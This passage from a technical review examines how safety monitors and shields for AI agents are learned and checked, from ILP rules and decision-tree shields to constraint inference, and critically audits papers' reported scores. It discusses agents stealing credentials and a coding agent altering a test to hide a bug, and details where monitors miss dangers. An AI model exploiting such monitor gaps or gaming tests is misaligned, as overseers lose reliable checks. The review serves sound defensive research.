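This formula forbids any contact with an outside host once the agent has read credentials. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), temporal logic has become the dominant specification language for verifying language-model agents. *VIGIL* (2026) enforces temporal policies of this kind by checking the whole recorded run before each decision, since a series of tool calls can break a policy even if each call is permitted on its own. The formula above would be a poor policy, because logging in to any outside service involves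 reading credentials and then contacting a host. A better policy would track the credentials and forbid sending them anywhere except the service they belong to.

A third option is a small state machine. For the theft, it would have the states "nothing read", "credentials read" and "danger", and would move to "danger" only if the agent contacted an outside host while the machine was in "credentials read". *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026) shows that ILASP can learn such machines from traces. One of its tasks requires an agent to visit a coffee machine and then an office, so the learned machine has to track whether the agent already has the coffee. *Automata from Agent Traces* (2026) extracts state machines from the traces of language-model agents without negative examples, and uses them to predict failures and stop runs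 early.

None of these remedies helps if the trace omits the relevant facts. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) replayed recorded attacks through temporal monitors and concluded that the monitors' value depends as much on what the trace records as on what their language can express. For example, if a log shows that the agent sent a request but omits the destination, no formula can distinguish a theft from a login.

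### How far to trust AutoSpec's scores

Ma and colleagues tested AutoSpec on 191 traces of agents running Python code, 91 of them unsafe, and on 100 traces of simulated household robots, 52 of them unsafe. They compared it with the original expert rules, a random search over edits, and a version of AutoSpec that ranks predicates by simple statistics instead of using ILASP. They also compared it with a language model that labels new traces after being given five safe and five unsafe examples.

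| Method | Code: precision | Code: recall | Code: F1 | Robots: precision | Robots: recall | Robots: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert rules | 0.544 | 0.974 | 0.698 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| Random search | 0.536 | 0.974 | 0.692 | 1.000 | 0.327 | 0.493 |
| AutoSpec without ILP | 1.000 | 0.316 | 0.480 | 1.000 | 0.500 | 0.667 |
| Language-model classifier | 1.000 | 0.684 | 0.813 | 0.842 | 0.923 | 0.881 |
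| AutoSpec | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.980 | 0.925 | 0.942 | 0.933 |

According to the paper, these scores are for traces held out from learning, but its error counts make this doubtful. On the code traces, the language-model classifier missed 12 unsafe traces and had a recall of 0.684, which implies 38 unsafe traces in the test. The other three baselines also imply 38. AutoSpec missed none and raised two false alarms, so its precision of 0.960 implies that it caught 48. Its row therefore cannot come from the same test as the others. The effect on F1 is small, since catching all 38 with two false alarms would have given 0.974.

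The robot results have a more serious problem. Every row implies 52 unsafe traces, the total in the dataset. If all of them were in the test, none were left to learn from. AutoSpec's scores in the table, 0.980 and 0.933, are also identical to those the paper reports elsewhere for the traces AutoSpec learned from. The most likely explanation is that the table gives AutoSpec's training scores.

In a separate experiment that is a better guide, Ma and colleagues learned rules from a random 70 per cent of each dataset and tested them on the other 30 per cent. The rules' F1 for code was 0.957, still well above the classifier's 0.813. Their F1 for robots was 0.842, below the classifier's 0.881, so there is no longer evidence that learned rules beat the classifier on robot tasks. It is unclear whether the classifier is better, because it was not scored on the same 30 per cent.

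These tests are also small. The robot test had 30 traces, and its precision of 0.800 and recall of 0.889 fit best with 16 of 18 unsafe traces caught and 4 of 12 safe traces flagged. A household robot that raised a false alarm on one in three safe traces would be very annoying to use. The code results fit best with 22 of 24 unsafe traces caught and no false alarms on 33 safe ones. But zero false alarms in 33 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 9 per cent, by the same arithmetic that gave 3/*p* for rare hazards. The sample bound also requires 244 examples even for a single short conjunction, and the rules for code were learned from about 134.

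The choice of traces probably inflates the code result further. Ma and colleagues took up to four unsafe traces from each of the 25 categories of danger in RedCode-Exec, a benchmark of risky code. After a random split, nearly every unsafe test trace shares a category with at least one training trace. In a category with four traces, the chance that a test trace does not is about 3 per cent. The test therefore measures how well the rules recognise new instances of familiar dangers, and provides little evidence about unfamiliar ones.

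Ma and colleagues had a language model write the safe code traces, instructing it to imitate the unsafe categories while avoiding the security predicates. A rule built from those predicates is very unlikely to raise a false alarm when none of them is true. Ma and colleagues nevertheless regard this as a hard test for false alarms, because the safe traces resemble the unsafe ones. The instructions did not always work, since the expert rule flagged 31 safe traces. But real coding agents routinely delete directories and send data to servers for good reasons, so their safe traces would trigger the predicates more often.

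The results support repairing the expert rules much more strongly than they support choosing rules over a classifier. On the robot traces, the expert rules missed two thirds of the dangers. The repaired rules missed about one in nine on the held-out traces, though the repair added some false alarms. ILASP also seems to matter, but the headline claim of up to 4.8 times higher F1 overstates its contribution. That figure compares 0.980 with 0.203 on code, when the starting rule was one that never fires. When it started from the expert rules, which is how Ma and colleagues intend AutoSpec to be used, the version without ILP reached 0.480 on code, about half of AutoSpec's score.

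Other systems turn errors into readable rules without an ILP solver. *AIR* (2026) adds or refines a guardrail rule after each incident, and incidents with its household robot fell from 67 to 5 and then to 2 over three rounds. The drop is impressive, but the incident count does not measure how many harmless plans the rules also blocked. *AgentGuard* (2026) learns rules for coding agents in a fixed format that states when a rule applies, what the agent must not do, any exceptions, and what to do instead. One rule forbids changing a test to hide a bug unless the task is to correct the test. Each rule links to the evidence behind it, which should help an auditor see why it exists. However, the conditions are in ordinary language, so something still has to judge whether a particular test "exposes the bug". In an ILP rule, this kind of judgement is made within the predicates, which an engineer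 can test one at a time.

### Learning runway rules from incident reports

AutoSpec needs traces that already have predicate values. In *World2Rules*, Wang, Patrikar and Scherer (2026) instead start from documents and images to learn what makes two aircraft on or near a runway likely to collide.

The dangerous examples come from aviation accident and incident reports, and the safe ones from recordings of routine traffic drawn on airport maps. A language model extracts facts from the reports, such as which aircraft was landing on which runway, and a vision-language model does the same for the maps. Popper then learns rules from these facts. Here is one of them:

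`collision(V0,V1) :- landing_runway(V1,V2), cross_runway(V0,V2)`

In words, aircraft V0 and V1 are in danger of colliding if V1 is landing on a runway V2 that V0 is crossing. Because V0, V1 and V2 are variables, the rule applies to every pair of aircraft at every airport. Experts fixed the vocabulary in advance. Three of its 13 entries only name the collision and mark the positive and negative examples, which leaves ten predicates for the rules to use.

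The language and vision models make mistakes, and a single wrong fact can make a perfect rule set impossible. Wang and colleagues therefore filter the data in four stages:

1. They check each extraction for errors of form and meaning, and discard it if it fails three times.
2. They pair each report with one scene of routine traffic and run Popper on the pair. If Popper finds no rule that separates the danger from the safe scene, they discard the pair.
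3. They add the remaining pairs one at a time, in the order of the reports' dates. After each addition, Popper must find a rule set that classifies everything so far without error. If it can't, they remove examples from the new pair until it can, or drop the pair entirely. If too many pairs are lost, they start again in a random order.
4. They delete any rule that covers less than a fifth as many dangerous examples as the best-supported rule.

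The test used 38 scenarios, 28 from real incidents and 10 constructed by hand, with 44 dangerous and 44 safe examples in total. All three methods learned from 300 reports.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| World2Rules | 94.0% |
| Language model writes the rules directly | 70.4% |
| Popper run once, without stages 2 and 3 | 50.8% |

The abstract describes the first result as 23.6 per cent and 43.2 per cent higher than the other two, but these figures are differences in percentage points. The relative gains are larger, at about 34 and 85 per cent.

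World2Rules had perfect precision and caught 39 of the 44 dangers (88.6 per cent recall). Popper without the filtering also raised no false alarms, but judging by its F1 score, it caught only 15. With only ten reports, the full method caught 16. Filtering therefore helped more than adding 290 reports to the unfiltered method would have, which suggests that extraction errors are the main obstacle to using ILP on documents.

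The comparison with the language model is less informative. The model, GPT-4o, was released in 2024 and received only the incident reports, whereas World2Rules also received examples of safe traffic. A current model with the same data might do much better. The experiment also does not compare readable rules with an opaque classifier, because the language model's output was logic rules too.

### What the filter throws away

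A report can fail the consistency checks because the language model misread it, in which case the only harm in discarding it is the lost data. A correct report can also fail because the vocabulary has no predicate for what made the situation dangerous.

Suppose one aircraft lands while another waits short of the runway with its nose slightly over the line. The vocabulary has "landing" and "holding short", but no term for the position of the nose. Routine traffic contains many safe scenes described by the same facts. Popper cannot learn a rule that flags the incident without also flagging those scenes, so the filter will discard the report.

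Discarding a report that needs a missing predicate does not reduce coverage, which depends on the vocabulary and was already incomplete, but it does remove evidence of the gap. A maintainer of World2Rules could recover that evidence by reading the discarded reports and separating the misreadings from the reports that need missing predicates. Wang and colleagues do not say how many reports they discarded, so the size of either group is unknown.

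The test could not have revealed such a gap either. Wang and colleagues wrote down the facts of each test scenario by hand, then confirmed that a hand-written rule set in the same vocabulary could classify every scenario correctly. Coverage on the test set is therefore 100 per cent by design. If the vocabulary could distinguish only 85 per cent of real dangers from safe traffic, and the rules caught 88.6 per cent of those, recall would be about 75 per cent. It would fall further if the monitor had to extract the facts automatically.

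The last stage can also discard rules for rare hazards. If the best-supported rule covers 50 dangerous examples, this stage deletes any rule that covers fewer than ten, although nine similar incidents would be a strong reason to keep a safety rule. Wang and colleagues prove that deleting rules cannot create false alarms on the training examples, but acknowledge that the remaining rules may miss dangers that the deleted ones caught. They also prove that, before this stage, the rules correctly classify all the training examples that survived the earlier filter, but the proof doesn't cover the examples that were filtered out. An auditor might prefer to see the weakly supported rules in a separate list, with the reports behind them.

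### Learning when some labels are wrong

Someone will eventually approve a dangerous action by mistake, or reject a harmless one. A single such error can make the original version of Popper lose the right rule. If someone labels a dangerous deletion "safe", the correct rule still flags it, so Popper rules out that rule and every more general one. Wahlig explains that Popper then either returns a rule set that fits the error or finds none. Wahlig's modified version tolerates errors better but runs more slowly.

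The usual alternative to discarding doubtful examples is to let the learner ignore them at a price. In the version of ILASP that Law and colleagues describe, each example has a penalty, and the solver minimises

score(*H*) = length of *H* + sum of the penalties of the examples that *H* gets wrong

On two artificial tasks, this approach kept accuracy well above 90 per cent even when 20 per cent of the labels were wrong, but those errors were random. A reviewer who doesn't recognise a certain kind of data leak will mislabel it every time, and the solver will have no basis for treating those labels as mistakes.

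The penalties also determine how often a danger must occur before the solver learns a rule for it. A rule with three conditions has a length of four, counting its conclusion. If the penalty for missing a dangerous trace is 1, adding the rule improves the score only if it catches at least five traces that the other rules miss. With four, the scores are equal, and with fewer, the solver leaves the rule out and treats the danger as noise. If the penalty for missing a dangerous trace is raised to 5, one trace is enough, but then one harmless trace mislabelled as dangerous can also produce a rule. Law and colleagues allow an infinite penalty for examples that the rules must get right, which would suit an accident that investigators have confirmed.

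Errors in the predicates need similar treatment. Parac and colleagues give the example of a coffee machine that stands on 2 of the 108 squares in a grid. A detector recognises it 99 per cent of the time and is also right 99 per cent of the time when there is no machine. Even so, when the detector fires, the chance that a machine is really there is

(0.99 × 2/108) / (0.99 × 2/108 + 0.01 × 106/108) ≈ 0.65

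because there are so many empty squares on which it can fire by mistake. Predicates for rare dangers will have the same problem. Instead of taking the detector at its word, Parac and colleagues generate several versions of each trace according to these probabilities, and set the penalties so that ILASP favours the traces it can be more certain about. Agents that used the resulting state machines performed about as well as agents with hand-written ones, and better than agents that relied on a neural network with memory.

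They also found that the method can treat rare but genuine behaviour as noise. To address this, they generate extra examples from the state machine learned so far, so that the learner retains what it has already learned. This would protect an existing safety rule whose examples have become scarce, perhaps because the monitor now prevents them. It would not help with a hazard that appears for the first time.

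An unbalanced set of examples can be as harmful as wrong labels. Incident reports contain only dangers, so a learner that minimises errors and the number of conditions in its rule will settle on "everything is dangerous", which fits them perfectly. Sharma, Dumančić and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Logical Rules using Minimum Message Length*, avoid this by choosing the rule that minimises the total number of bits needed to describe both the rule and the examples. Suppose there are ten possible cases and the learner has seen three. If a rule covers only four cases, including those three, there are four ways to choose three of them, so specifying the examples takes 2 bits. If a rule covers all ten, there are 120 ways, which takes about 6.9 bits. The learner therefore chooses the broader rule only if that rule can be described in at least 4.9 fewer bits than the narrower one.

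With only positive examples, a practical version of this method scored 9.2 percentage points higher than the standard error count on balanced accuracy, which gives positive and negative test cases equal weight. With only negative examples, the advantage was 25.9 points. Sharma and colleagues found no significant difference between the two on data with random label errors. The method is therefore promising for incident reports that have no matching record of safe operation, but not as a way to handle bad labels.

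### Rules that describe an agent's habits

ILP can also learn rules from traces without safety labels, by treating each action the agent took as a positive example. These rules describe how the agent chooses actions (its policy), but they can look very much like safety rules.

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026), Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues applied ILASP to a simulated car that had learned to cross a road junction. According to the learned rules, the car chooses its speed mainly by its distance from other vehicles, and accelerates only when none is in the way. To measure how well the rules fit, they calculate how often the rules predict an action when the car takes it. Rules that accurately described a reckless driver would also score highly. *Learning Compositional Symbolic Task Rules from Demonstrations with Inductive Logic Programming*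 (2026) similarly uses Popper to learn rules for carrying out a demonstrated task. Breaking one of those rules means doing the task differently, which may be safe.

Rules about what an agent avoids may not be about danger. In *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues used a rule learner called RIPPER to extract such rules from agents that had learned to play Pac-Man. One rule is to avoid going north when a ghost is close in that direction, and another is to avoid going north when there is a wall there. Running into a ghost ends the game, while running into a wall only wastes a move, but both actions produce an "avoid" rule because both have a low expected reward. Constraint learning has the same ambiguity between actions that are prohibited and actions the agent merely dislikes.

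The agents' habits were also incomplete. Some had learned to avoid a useless move in one direction but not in the others. When Tappler and colleagues rotated the learned rules to cover all four directions and enforced the most useful ones, the average score in the original-sized level rose from about 1,591 to 2,014. Training the agents for twice as long did not help. A monitor whose definition of danger came from these agents would have had the same gaps. Policy rules are more useful to an auditor who already has separate safety rules, because the auditor can look for situations where the policy rules recommend an action that the safety rules forbid, and test them before the agent gets there.

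## Experiments with decision-tree shields

ILP learns rules directly from labelled traces, whereas a decision-tree shield is usually built in two steps. Software first uses a model of the environment to calculate which actions are too risky, and a tree learner then converts the result into a decision tree. The next section covers work in which researchers fitted trees directly to demonstrations of safe behaviour.

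### From a model to a table of allowed actions

Suppose a robot can walk out along an icy ledge that is three tiles long and ends at a wall. Each step from a ledge tile has a 3 per cent chance of ending in a fall. The shield allows an action if its risk is at most 0.075. As before, the risk is calculated as if the robot will behave as safely as possible after that action, which here means walking straight back to solid ground.

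A program can calculate these risks in rounds, a method called value iteration. After one round, each ledge tile has a risk of 0.03, the chance of falling on the next step. The second round looks two steps ahead. A robot on tile 2 has to survive one step from there and another from tile 1, so its risk rises to 0.03 + 0.97 × 0.03, or about 0.059. The third round raises the risk on tile 3 to about 0.087, and further rounds change nothing. The program then works out the risk of each action from the tile it leads to:

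| Position | Risk of walking back | Risk of walking on | Allowed | Category |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solid ground | 0 | 0.030 | both | safe |
| Tile 1 | 0.030 | 0.087 | back | critical |
| Tile 2 | 0.059 | 0.115 | back | critical |
| Tile 3 | 0.087 | 0.115 | back | dangerous |

The categories in the last column come from Rieder and colleagues. In a safe state, every action is within the threshold. In a critical state, only some actions are. In a dangerous state, the failure has not happened yet, but no action is within the threshold, and the shield allows only the least risky one. In an unsafe state, the failure has already happened.

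Pranger and Könighofer provide software that generates the model of a simulated grid world from the simulator in a single call, so nobody has to write it by hand. Users can read the model but don't have to, and any mistake in the simulator passes into the shield unless someone chooses to check.

### Three small trees instead of one large one

A shield often allows several actions in the same state. A single tree therefore has to separate states by the exact set of actions allowed in each, which can make it very large. Rieder and colleagues split the explanation into three parts:

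- A category tree sorts all states into safe, critical, dangerous and unsafe.
- An action tree shows which actions the shield allows. Each critical or dangerous leaf of the category tree has its own.
- A consequence tree shows how one particular blocked action could lead to failure.

In the earlier car example, the category tree classifies the state as critical because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 metres away. The action tree contains the five-metre braking rule, and the consequence tree shows the collision that the rule prevents.

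The frozen-lake experiment gives the clearest example of a consequence tree. An agent crosses a grid of ice with holes in it, and on each move it has a 0.05 chance of slipping in a different direction. The risk threshold is 0.075, and risk is calculated over an unlimited number of future moves. At position (6, 7), the shield blocks a move north. To explain why, the software assumes that the agent moves north and then always takes the safest available action. It lists the sequences of events that end in a hole, starting with the most probable, and stops once their combined probability passes the threshold, in this case at 0.08. It then merges sequences that begin the same way to form the tree.

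The 0.08 is therefore a lower bound on the risk, because the tree omits any less probable ways of falling in. That justifies blocking the move, but an auditor cannot tell from it how far the risk exceeds the threshold.

The category and action trees reproduce the shield exactly. The tree learner is given the correct answer for every state in the model, so it never has to generalise to unseen states, and it adds questions until every leaf contains only one answer. The trees' precision and recall relative to the shield are therefore both 1 by construction.

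A missing predicate is also less harmful here than in ILP. The tree learner can always compare a raw variable, such as the agent's *x* coordinate, with a constant, and enough comparisons will isolate any state, so a missing predicate makes the tree larger rather than wrong. For the frozen lake, Rieder and colleagues supplied the distance to the nearest hole, overall and in each compass direction, which lets one question cover many squares.

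### How much smaller the trees are

Rieder and colleagues compared the trees with the original lookup tables in a highway simulation with two or three lanes, where the car's speed was either fixed or variable:

| Highway | Table entries | Nodes in a single tree | Nodes in the category tree | Average nodes in an action tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
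| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45.1 |

(For the largest case, the paper's appendix gives slightly different sizes of just under 70 nodes for the category tree and 36 for the average action tree.)

Most of the reduction comes from replacing the table with even a single tree. In the largest case, the table has about 400 times as many entries as the single tree has nodes. Splitting the tree into levels reduces how much a person has to read to understand one decision, but it may not reduce the total number of nodes. A yes-or-no tree with 57 nodes has 29 leaves. If 12 of those leaves each need an action tree of average size, the whole set has about 600 nodes, more than the single tree. The split helps an operator who wants to know why the car refused to change lanes, but an auditor who has to approve the entire shield may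 have just as much to read as before.

Some trees are also much larger than these averages. In the two-lane case with variable speed, one action tree has 81 nodes and the others are small. In the largest case, the category tree is big because of special situations in which the car can move to the right-hand lane and brake in time, or move back. Rieder and colleagues say that a predicate for these situations would shrink the tree drastically, but an expert would have to think of it.

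The frozen lake shows a similar effect. On random grids of up to 50 by 50 squares, the trees stayed small when about 4 per cent of the squares were holes. At 20 per cent, they grew with the grid, because several holes close together make it harder to separate critical squares from dangerous ones. The size of a tree therefore depends partly on how far apart the hazards are.

In these experiments, Rieder and colleagues measured readability only by node count, and they leave a user study to future work. Fewer nodes probably make a tree easier to read, but size alone is weak evidence that people understand it, especially since an experiment with human readers, described later, found no benefit from the tree format.

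### Limiting the risk of a whole run

As in the earlier example of an agent that repeatedly takes a 0.1 risk, a threshold on each action does not limit the risk of a whole run. A shield that capped the total risk would solve this, but it would sometimes have to block an agent that would have respected the cap. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* proves this, and an example with two rooms illustrates the proof. A coin flip sends the agent into the left or the right room, each of which has a harmless action and a fatal one, and the cap is 0.5. An agent that would choose the fatal action in only one of the rooms respects the cap, but an agent that would choose it in both is certain to die. When an agent chooses the fatal action in one room, the run so far contains no information about what it would have done in the other. To guarantee the cap, the shield must therefore block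 the fatal action in at least one room, which interferes with an agent that would choose it only there.

The paper therefore settles for shields that are safe and become more permissive over time. They begin by allowing only the safest actions. After each run, the software reviews the choices that the shield blocked and the events that led to them. It allows a blocked choice only if the worst behaviour then possible stays within the cap. In a power-management task with a cap of 0.05, a conventional threshold shield allowed everything, and the agent failed with probability 0.479. The growing shield reduced this to 0.047 while allowing 84 per cent of the agent's choices, compared with 77 per cent for a shield that allowed only the safest actions. But the gain in permissiveness depends on the agent. In one drone task with an agent that acted at random, the growing shield was no more permissive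 than the strictest one.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues avoid the two-room problem by having the agent declare, with each action, how much risk it may still take in each possible next state. Each run starts with a risk budget, and the shield checks that the average of the declared amounts does not exceed what is left. In the two-room example, the agent must commit to an allocation before the coin flip, for instance 1 in the left room and 0 in the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that this method caps the total risk and, under mild assumptions, still lets the agent earn essentially all the reward that a safe policy could.

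These guarantees make a shield harder to read. Whether it allows an action may depend on how the agent reached the current state or how much budget remains, so a tree that tests only the current state cannot reproduce the shield's decisions. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* also tests a version that ignores the history, which would be easier to write as a tree. This version did about as well as the full one on the power-management task. In a small corridor with a cap of 0.1, however, it allowed only 2 per cent of a reward-seeking agent's choices, while the version with memory allowed 20 per cent.

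### Learning the model from traces

All the shields described so far, including those of Rieder and colleagues, depend on a model that somebody supplies. Rieder and colleagues' readable trees therefore contain nothing learned from an agent's experience. Two papers from 2022 describe methods that learn the model from traces while the agent trains, although a person still defines what counts as failure.

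*Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) presents an algorithm that learns an automaton, a state machine like those in the previous section. The algorithm, a variant of RPNI, first arranges the traces in a tree, in which traces that begin identically share a branch. Each point in the tree represents one exact history, so at this stage the tree contains no information about anything the agent has not tried. The algorithm then merges points whose recorded futures do not conflict.

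Suppose turning left at one corner led to a crash. The agent has never turned left at a second corner, but going forward and turning right had the same results at both. If the algorithm merges the two corners, the shield will also block a left turn at the second, before the agent has crashed there. The merge is a guess, and if the second corner is different, the shield blocks a harmless action. Waga and colleagues reduce such mistakes by merging two points only if they share a long enough recorded continuation. Their shield also allows any action whose result is unknown.

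The experiments covered seven simulated tasks, with 30 training runs per task, and compared the dynamic shield with training without a shield and with safe padding, an earlier method that learns a model but does not merge situations in this way. The dynamic shield had the fewest training episodes with undesired behaviour on every task, but the size of the reduction varied a lot. In a car-racing game, it was about 77 per cent. In a grid shared with a second robot that moved randomly, the number of these episodes fell from 6,996 without a shield to 5,623, or about 20 per cent, while safe padding raised it to 7,322.

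Agents that had fewer accidents in training were not always safer in testing. In the shared grid, the best agents trained with the dynamic shield behaved safely in 73 per cent of test episodes, compared with 80 per cent for those trained without it. Waga and colleagues think that merging had also blocked useful exploration. In a taxi task, the figure was 100 per cent with the shield and 57 per cent without it.

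Their method assumes that the environment is deterministic once the shield has observed both the agent's action and the environment's response. Tappler, Pranger and colleagues drop this assumption in *Automata Learning meets Shielding* (2022). Their algorithm, IOALERGIA, merges two points in the traces if a statistical test finds no significant difference between what followed them, and uses the observed frequencies as transition probabilities. After every 1,000 training episodes, they learn a new model from all the traces so far and build a new shield from it, for 30 rounds.

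The experiments used 24 grid worlds with pits and slippery tiles, in three layouts and eight sizes, and each experiment was repeated 30 times. The paper plots violations as curves and gives no totals. In the three smallest versions of two layouts, the shield made almost no difference. In the larger versions, it reduced violations and helped the agents learn. In the fourth-smallest zigzag world, for example, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the third layout, the shield had hardly any effect at any size because agents could find safe routes without it.

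The learner's input at each step was the type of terrain and whether there was a pit on each neighbouring square, so it had to learn how the ice behaved but not which squares were deadly. Tappler and colleagues acknowledge that, even with this help, the agent must experience some violations before the shield can prevent others. They treat untried actions as harmless during training, because blocking them would stop exploration, but propose treating them as unsafe in the final shield.

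### Later results on learned models

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) simplify the learning problem by assuming that the possible transitions are known and only their probabilities are missing. By default, they estimate a range for each probability, build the shield for the worst case within those ranges, and rebuild it every 1,000 episodes. They set the shield's risk threshold to 0.05 over the next 100 steps.

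In a task where the agent collects rewards near a gravity well, the final unshielded agent crashed in 99.2 per cent of episodes. With the learned shield, the rate was 3.9 per cent, close to the 4.5 per cent achieved with a shield built from the true model. But the learned shield was more restrictive, and its agent earned an average reward of about 8, compared with about 20 with the true-model shield. In an aircraft task, 8.3 per cent of episodes were unsafe even though the shield used worst-case estimates.

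Brorholt and colleagues attribute the aircraft result to a side effect of the shield's caution. The agent finds an acceptable route early and gathers a lot of data on it, so the worst-case estimate for that route improves. Other routes still look dangerous because the agent has hardly tried them. The shield then keeps the agent on the familiar route, so the agent never collects the data that might show another to be safer. This happens because the worst-case calculation treats an action known to be risky the same as one that nobody has measured.

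The remedy is to let the agent take a random action on 5 per cent of steps without checking it against the shield, which gives up some protection during training to get a better model. Rebuilding the shield more often did not reliably help. In a task where the agent has to get past a predator, rebuilding every 250 episodes instead of every 1,000 raised the share of unsafe episodes from 4.5 to 9.7 per cent.

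Hamel-De le Court and colleagues collected the data before training, using a simulator to sample every action in every state between 10 and 20,000 times. From these samples, they calculated a range for each probability, which gave a guarantee that holds with 95 per cent confidence. When they used single best estimates instead, the shield often missed its safety target with small and moderate samples. With very few samples, the ranges were sometimes so wide that no shield could meet the target. Their method gives the strongest guarantee available for a learned model, but it requires a simulator in which trying every dangerous action thousands of times does no harm.

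### How a wrong model becomes an exact tree

Suppose the robot's designers do not know how slippery the ledge is, and the robot has taken 50 steps there without falling. If the true risk of falling is 3 per cent per step, the probability of this is 0.97⁵⁰, or about 22 per cent. The best single estimate of the risk is then zero. A model using that estimate assigns zero risk to every action on the ledge, so the shield allows them all. An exact category tree then needs only one leaf, labelled "safe", which makes it as readable as a tree can be when readability is measured by node count.

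Using a range of possible risks would prevent this particular mistake. Fifty steps without a fall are compatible with a risk of up to about 6 per cent per step. If the shield used that upper figure, it would still let the robot step onto tile 1 and stop it from going further.

Such errors can arise before anyone estimates a probability. If the traces record the tile but not the temperature, the model averages over icy and dry days, so it underestimates the risk on icy days. Merging two different situations into one can add another error.

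A supplied model can be wrong too. Rieder and colleagues set the risk threshold to zero in their highway experiments, so the shield should have prevented every crash. A few crashes still happened during training in the three-lane case with variable speed, and they attribute these to inaccuracies in the model. The 555-node tree for that case matches its shield in every state, so it also reproduces any errors in the shield.

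Even a small error in the model can change a verdict that is close to the threshold. In the frozen-lake example, every sequence in the consequence tree includes at least one slip. If the true chance of slipping were 0.045 instead of 0.05, the combined probability of those sequences would fall to about 0.072, which is too low to justify blocking the move north.

The shield calculation also introduces errors if its horizon, the number of steps it looks ahead, is too short. Brorholt and colleagues tested a choice between a safe road and a more rewarding but riskier one, each 100 steps long. With a horizon of 75 steps, the final agent took the riskier road, and 40.1 per cent of its runs were unsafe. With a horizon of 100 steps, no runs were unsafe. In the gravity task, extending the horizon from 6 steps to 100 reduced the share of unsafe runs from 47.1 to 4.0 per cent. A tree would describe shields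 with short and long horizons equally exactly, and its questions would not reveal which horizon was used.

None of the three papers that learn a model during training turns the resulting shield into a tree, so they do not show how large or stable such trees would be. Rebuilding a shield could change its tree, and an auditor would then have to review the new one.

Of the three trees, the consequence tree is the most likely to help an engineer catch a modelling error, because it shows concrete events that she can compare with what she knows about the ice. But the software builds one only when the shield blocks an action. If the model wrongly represents the ledge as safe, the shield lets the robot walk along it, and the engineer has no consequence tree to check.

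## Experiments that infer constraints from acceptable behaviour

The trees in the previous section describe shields that software had already computed. Researchers can also fit a tree or a formula directly to recordings of an expert's acceptable behaviour, without any examples of danger. The learner must then infer which of the things the expert never did were dangerous.

### What the expert gave up reward to avoid

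Inverse constrained reinforcement learning looks for what the expert avoided even though avoiding it reduced its reward. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual procedure as a loop. The learner trains an agent to earn as much reward as possible, compares its path with the expert's, and forbids places where the agent goes but the expert does not. It then trains a new agent under this constraint and repeats the comparison until the agent behaves like the expert.

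Suppose three routes lead to a goal and earn rewards of 10, 9 and 5, and the expert always takes the one worth 9. A common assumption is that experts choose each permitted route with a probability proportional to e^reward, so they usually prefer better routes but sometimes take worse ones. The learner can then calculate how well each possible constraint explains the expert's choice:

| Constraint | Probability of the expert's route |
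|---|---|
| None | 0.268 |
| The route worth 10 is forbidden | 0.982 |
| The route worth 5 is forbidden | 0.269 |

Forbidding the best route explains the expert's choice almost completely. The learner doesn't also forbid the worst route, because doing so explains hardly anything and the learner is penalised for the size of the constraint. The worst route may be the most dangerous of the three, but the expert had little reason to take it anyway, so her behaviour provides almost no evidence about its safety.

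The same approach can also forbid too much. In an experiment in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, two types of simulated traveller crossed a six-by-six grid. One preferred grass, the other rocks, and neither could enter water. Given ten paths from each type, the learner correctly identified the water as forbidden, but it also forbade several ordinary tiles that neither type had visited.

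### Enclosing the expert's behaviour in boxes

Baert, Leroux and Simoens (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints From Demonstration Using One-Class Decision Trees*, store the constraint in a decision tree that people can read, whereas many methods of this kind use a neural network. A one-class tree learns from examples of only one class, in this case the expert's states and actions, while an ordinary decision tree learns to separate two classes, such as safe and dangerous. The one-class tree encloses the examples in boxes, and everything outside the boxes counts as dangerous. At each step, the algorithm looks for clusters along every feature and splits the data on the feature that separates the clusters most cleanly.

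In their example, a robot has to travel from (0.1, 0.1) to (0.9, 0.9). The experts go along the bottom and then up the right-hand side to avoid a forbidden area, and the tree encloses their paths in two boxes:

- *x* from 0.1 to 0.7 and *y* from 0.1 to 0.3
- *x* from 0.7 to 0.9 and *y* from 0.1 to 0.9

The area outside the boxes becomes a formula with six clauses, and a state is dangerous if any of them is true:

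```
x < 0.1
x > 0.9
0.1 < x < 0.7 and y < 0.1
0.1 < x < 0.7 and y > 0.3
0.7 < x < 0.9 and y < 0.1
0.7 < x < 0.9 and y > 0.9
```

Baert and colleagues then train an agent on the task, with a cost for entering dangerous states, and record how often each clause is true when the software checks it. They prune clauses for which this share is below a threshold, which is 0.001 for the formulas they print. In the example, half of the straight line from start to goal violates the fourth clause, and none of it violates the others. An agent trying to reach the goal quickly will therefore violate the fourth clause often. After pruning, only this clause is left:

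`dangerous if 0.1 < x < 0.7 and y > 0.3`

They reason that if a rewarding route breaks a clause, the expert probably had a reason to avoid that route. This is sensible, but the other clauses may still be necessary. Suppose a ditch runs along the bottom, where *y* is below 0.1, and the experts stayed out of it on purpose. An agent heading up and to the right has no reason to go there, so the procedure prunes both clauses that would have kept the robot out. The mistake has no effect until someone gives the robot a goal near the bottom edge, and then the monitor lets it drive into the ditch.

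Which clauses are pruned therefore depends on what one learner tended to do on one task. For a safety monitor, it would be better to keep the pruned clauses as warnings for a person to review, at least until agents with other goals have tested them.

### The mistake about convexity

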